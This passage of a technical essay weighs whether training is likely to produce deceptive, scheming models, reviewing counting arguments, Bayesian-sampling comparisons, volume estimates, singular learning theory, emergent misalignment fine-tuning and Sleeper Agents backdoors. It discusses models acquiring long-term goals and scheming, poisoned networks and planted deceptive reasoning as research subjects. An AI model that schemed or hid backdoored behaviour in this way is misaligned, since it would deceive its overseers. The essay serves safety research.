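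Belrose and Hubinger came close to agreeing on what to measure. Belrose replied to Hubinger that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger was happy to count parameter settings instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough. Belrose accepted weighting the settings by the distribution from which training draws its starting parameters, but did not accept calling this a counting argument.

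Compression bounds provide part of the evidence, because they show that trained networks have much shorter descriptions than their parameter counts suggest. But they can't rank an honest model against a deceptive one of similar length. For a model with 100 million parameters, random variation alone could change the length of a requential code by about a million bits, while the safety claim depends on a difference of about 20 bits.

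The path to the final model also matters, because training proceeds in small steps. Changing a goal from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins for all time" might turn a model into a schemer, but a partial change might not increase its reward. Carlsmith considers this a strong objection to the idea that training would actively create long-term goals, but he can't rule that idea out. A model could also acquire a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understands its situation.

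### Comparing training with random guessing

One way to learn what training favours is to compare it with guessing. Draw random parameters from the distribution that training starts from, and keep the network only if it fits the training data $S$. If $P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce the function $f$, this procedure returns a function that fits the data with probability

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits }S}P(g)}.$$

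This is the Bayesian posterior under the prior defined by the network's architecture and starting distribution. It is compared with $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the share of training runs that end in $f$ when the network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared SGD with Bayesian sampling on a small network, using an approximation to compute the Bayesian probabilities. Two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as random guessing would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran much more extensive experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD's probabilities correlated closely with them. Both procedures mostly returned simple functions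 that generalized well, so SGD was not the main source of the bias towards simplicity.

If the same held for language models, $\varepsilon/w$ would be the ratio of two probabilities under random guessing. Measuring it would require telling $h$ and $h'$ apart, but Mingard and colleagues distinguish functions by how they classify a test set, so two networks that differ only under a condition missing from that set count as the same function. The agreement would also have to be far more precise, because a correlation across hundreds of orders of magnitude can be excellent even if individual probabilities are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

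Developers could avoid the approximation by repeating the training many times and counting how often it produces a deceptive model. But to show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a million runs, they would need about 3 million runs without a deceptive model, and a reliable test for deception.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the prior weight of a trained network and its near neighbours. They repeatedly start from the trained parameters and move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount, usually a divergence of 0.01 nats. If $r_i$ is the distance moved in direction $i$ and $N$ is the number of parameters, the volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of $r_i^N$. Weighting the volume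 by the starting distribution turns it into a probability.

Because of the large exponent, a few unusually long directions contribute nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. A simple average is therefore typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for this, but they don't know how close the result is to the true volume.

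For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store one at full precision.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when they measured it only on training images that both networks handled equally well. This is encouraging because the measurement detected bad generalization without using any examples of it. They hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming.

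However, a small volume suggests that a model is complex, not that it is deceptive. If a deceptive model were simpler than the intended one, it would tend to have the larger volume. The neighbourhood of $h$ might also include $h'$, if the two have similar parameters and behave the same on the data used for the measurement.

The volume estimates are also far too imprecise. With 31 million parameters, a 1% error in the typical distance changes the estimated volume by about 445,000 bits. Estimating the volume to within 20 bits would require an error in that distance below one part in 2 million.

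Even an exact volume would give only the prior weight, and Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They suggest measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. The probability of that set would be almost exactly the chance that training produces the behaviour, which we need to estimate $\varepsilon/w$.

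### The free-energy account

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the Bayesian posterior divides its weight between regions of parameter space as the amount of data grows. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. Let $Z_n(U)$ be the total weight of a region $U$ after $n$ examples, before normalization. Its negative logarithm, the free energy, is approximately

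$$-\ln Z_n(U)\approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda(u)\ln n.$$

Here $u$ is the best solution in the region and $\ell_n(u)$ is its average log loss in nats. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(u)$ measures complexity by how quickly the volume of parameters with loss within $c$ of the best shrinks as $c$ decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to $c^{\lambda}$. With $n$ examples, only parameters with loss within about $1/n$ of the best keep much weight, which leaves a volume of around $n^{-\lambda}$.

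If $u$ is a simple misaligned solution and $v$ is a complex aligned one, the log-odds of their regions $U$ and $V$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)}\approx n\left[\ell_n(v)-\ell_n(u)\right]+\left[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\right]\ln n.$$

Suppose the aligned solution's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per example, but its coefficient is higher by 100. After a million examples, the loss term is −1,000 and the coefficient term is about 1,382, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the misaligned solution. After 2 million, the terms are −2,000 and about 1,451, so it favours the aligned one, with the switch at about 1.4 million. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that training data can specify the right behaviour perfectly and still lead to a simpler, less aligned solution. They expect pruning and quantization to make this worse by giving up accuracy for simplicity, which is a drawback of compressing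 a model to get a better certificate.

A deceptive model can match the intended model's loss exactly, in which case the first term is zero and the odds are about $n^{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}$. The odds in favour of the simpler solution therefore grow without limit as data are added. This is consistent with the earlier result that the data cancel out between two fixed models, because the odds here compare regions of parameter space. More data also eliminate slightly worse neighbours in each region, and eliminate more of them around a complex solution.

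With a billion examples, odds of a million to one in favour of the intended model require its coefficient to be lower by about 0.67. The coefficient can be as high as 500 million in a network with a billion parameters, so it would have to be measured very precisely. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, which could add up to more than 20 bits, or about a factor of a million in the odds.

The theory concerns Bayesian inference, and SGD may behave differently. In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and later moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. The theory would predict this order, although here the simple solution was the better one.

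### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments can compare solutions that fit the training data but differ elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. This is surprising because the model could have learned the narrow rule of writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before.

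Soligo and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning leads to the general solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters achieves a low training loss, and stable if perturbing that change raises the loss only a little.

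Both properties increase a solution's weight under a bell-curve prior centred on the original model. If the prior has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the posterior for parameter change $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i\left[\frac{\mu_i^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{\sigma}{s_i}+\frac{s_i^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12\right].$$

An efficient solution has a small first term, and a stable one has a smaller second term because it tolerates a larger $s_i$. Suppose that $\sigma=1$, that the squared changes sum to 100 for the general solution and 120 for the narrow one, and that the general solution tolerates perturbations twice as large in ten directions. If the perturbations are small, the general solution has an advantage of about 14 bits from efficiency and 10 from stability, which gives odds of roughly 20 million to 1 in its favour. These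 figures are invented, but they show how measuring these quantities could in principle yield an estimate of $\varepsilon/w$.

The result is mildly reassuring about arbitrary triggers, since training favoured a rule that applies everywhere over one that depends on the subject. But the favoured rule was also more harmful. A model that works out for itself when to misbehave might resemble the general rule more than the narrow one, because it follows one goal everywhere.

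In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, to see whether any led to a less harmful solution. No run combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects, and apparent exceptions shrank as they evaluated the models on more questions. This suggests a strong bias towards the more harmful solution, but only for one model and one dataset.

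Part of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than from learning a harmful general rule. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. In other tests, a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in its later alignment scores across questions. An estimate of $\varepsilon/w$ for fine-tuning therefore has to account for the original model.

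The measurements can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because of response length. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. Researchers would have to rule out effects like these before they could interpret a difference of 20 bits.

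The models in these experiments misbehave openly, so they are not deceptive. A more relevant comparison would use a deceptive model that matches an honest one on all the training data. The models with planted backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* come closer to this. Hubinger has pointed out that safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, and considers this strong evidence that training would not remove such reasoning by itself. Critics answered that reasoning researchers install deliberately may respond to training differently from reasoning that arises from a model's own goals.

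Even a perfect comparison would cover only one deceptive model, but $\varepsilon$ is the total weight of all malign models. Measuring known examples can therefore give only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, and a safety claim requires an upper bound.
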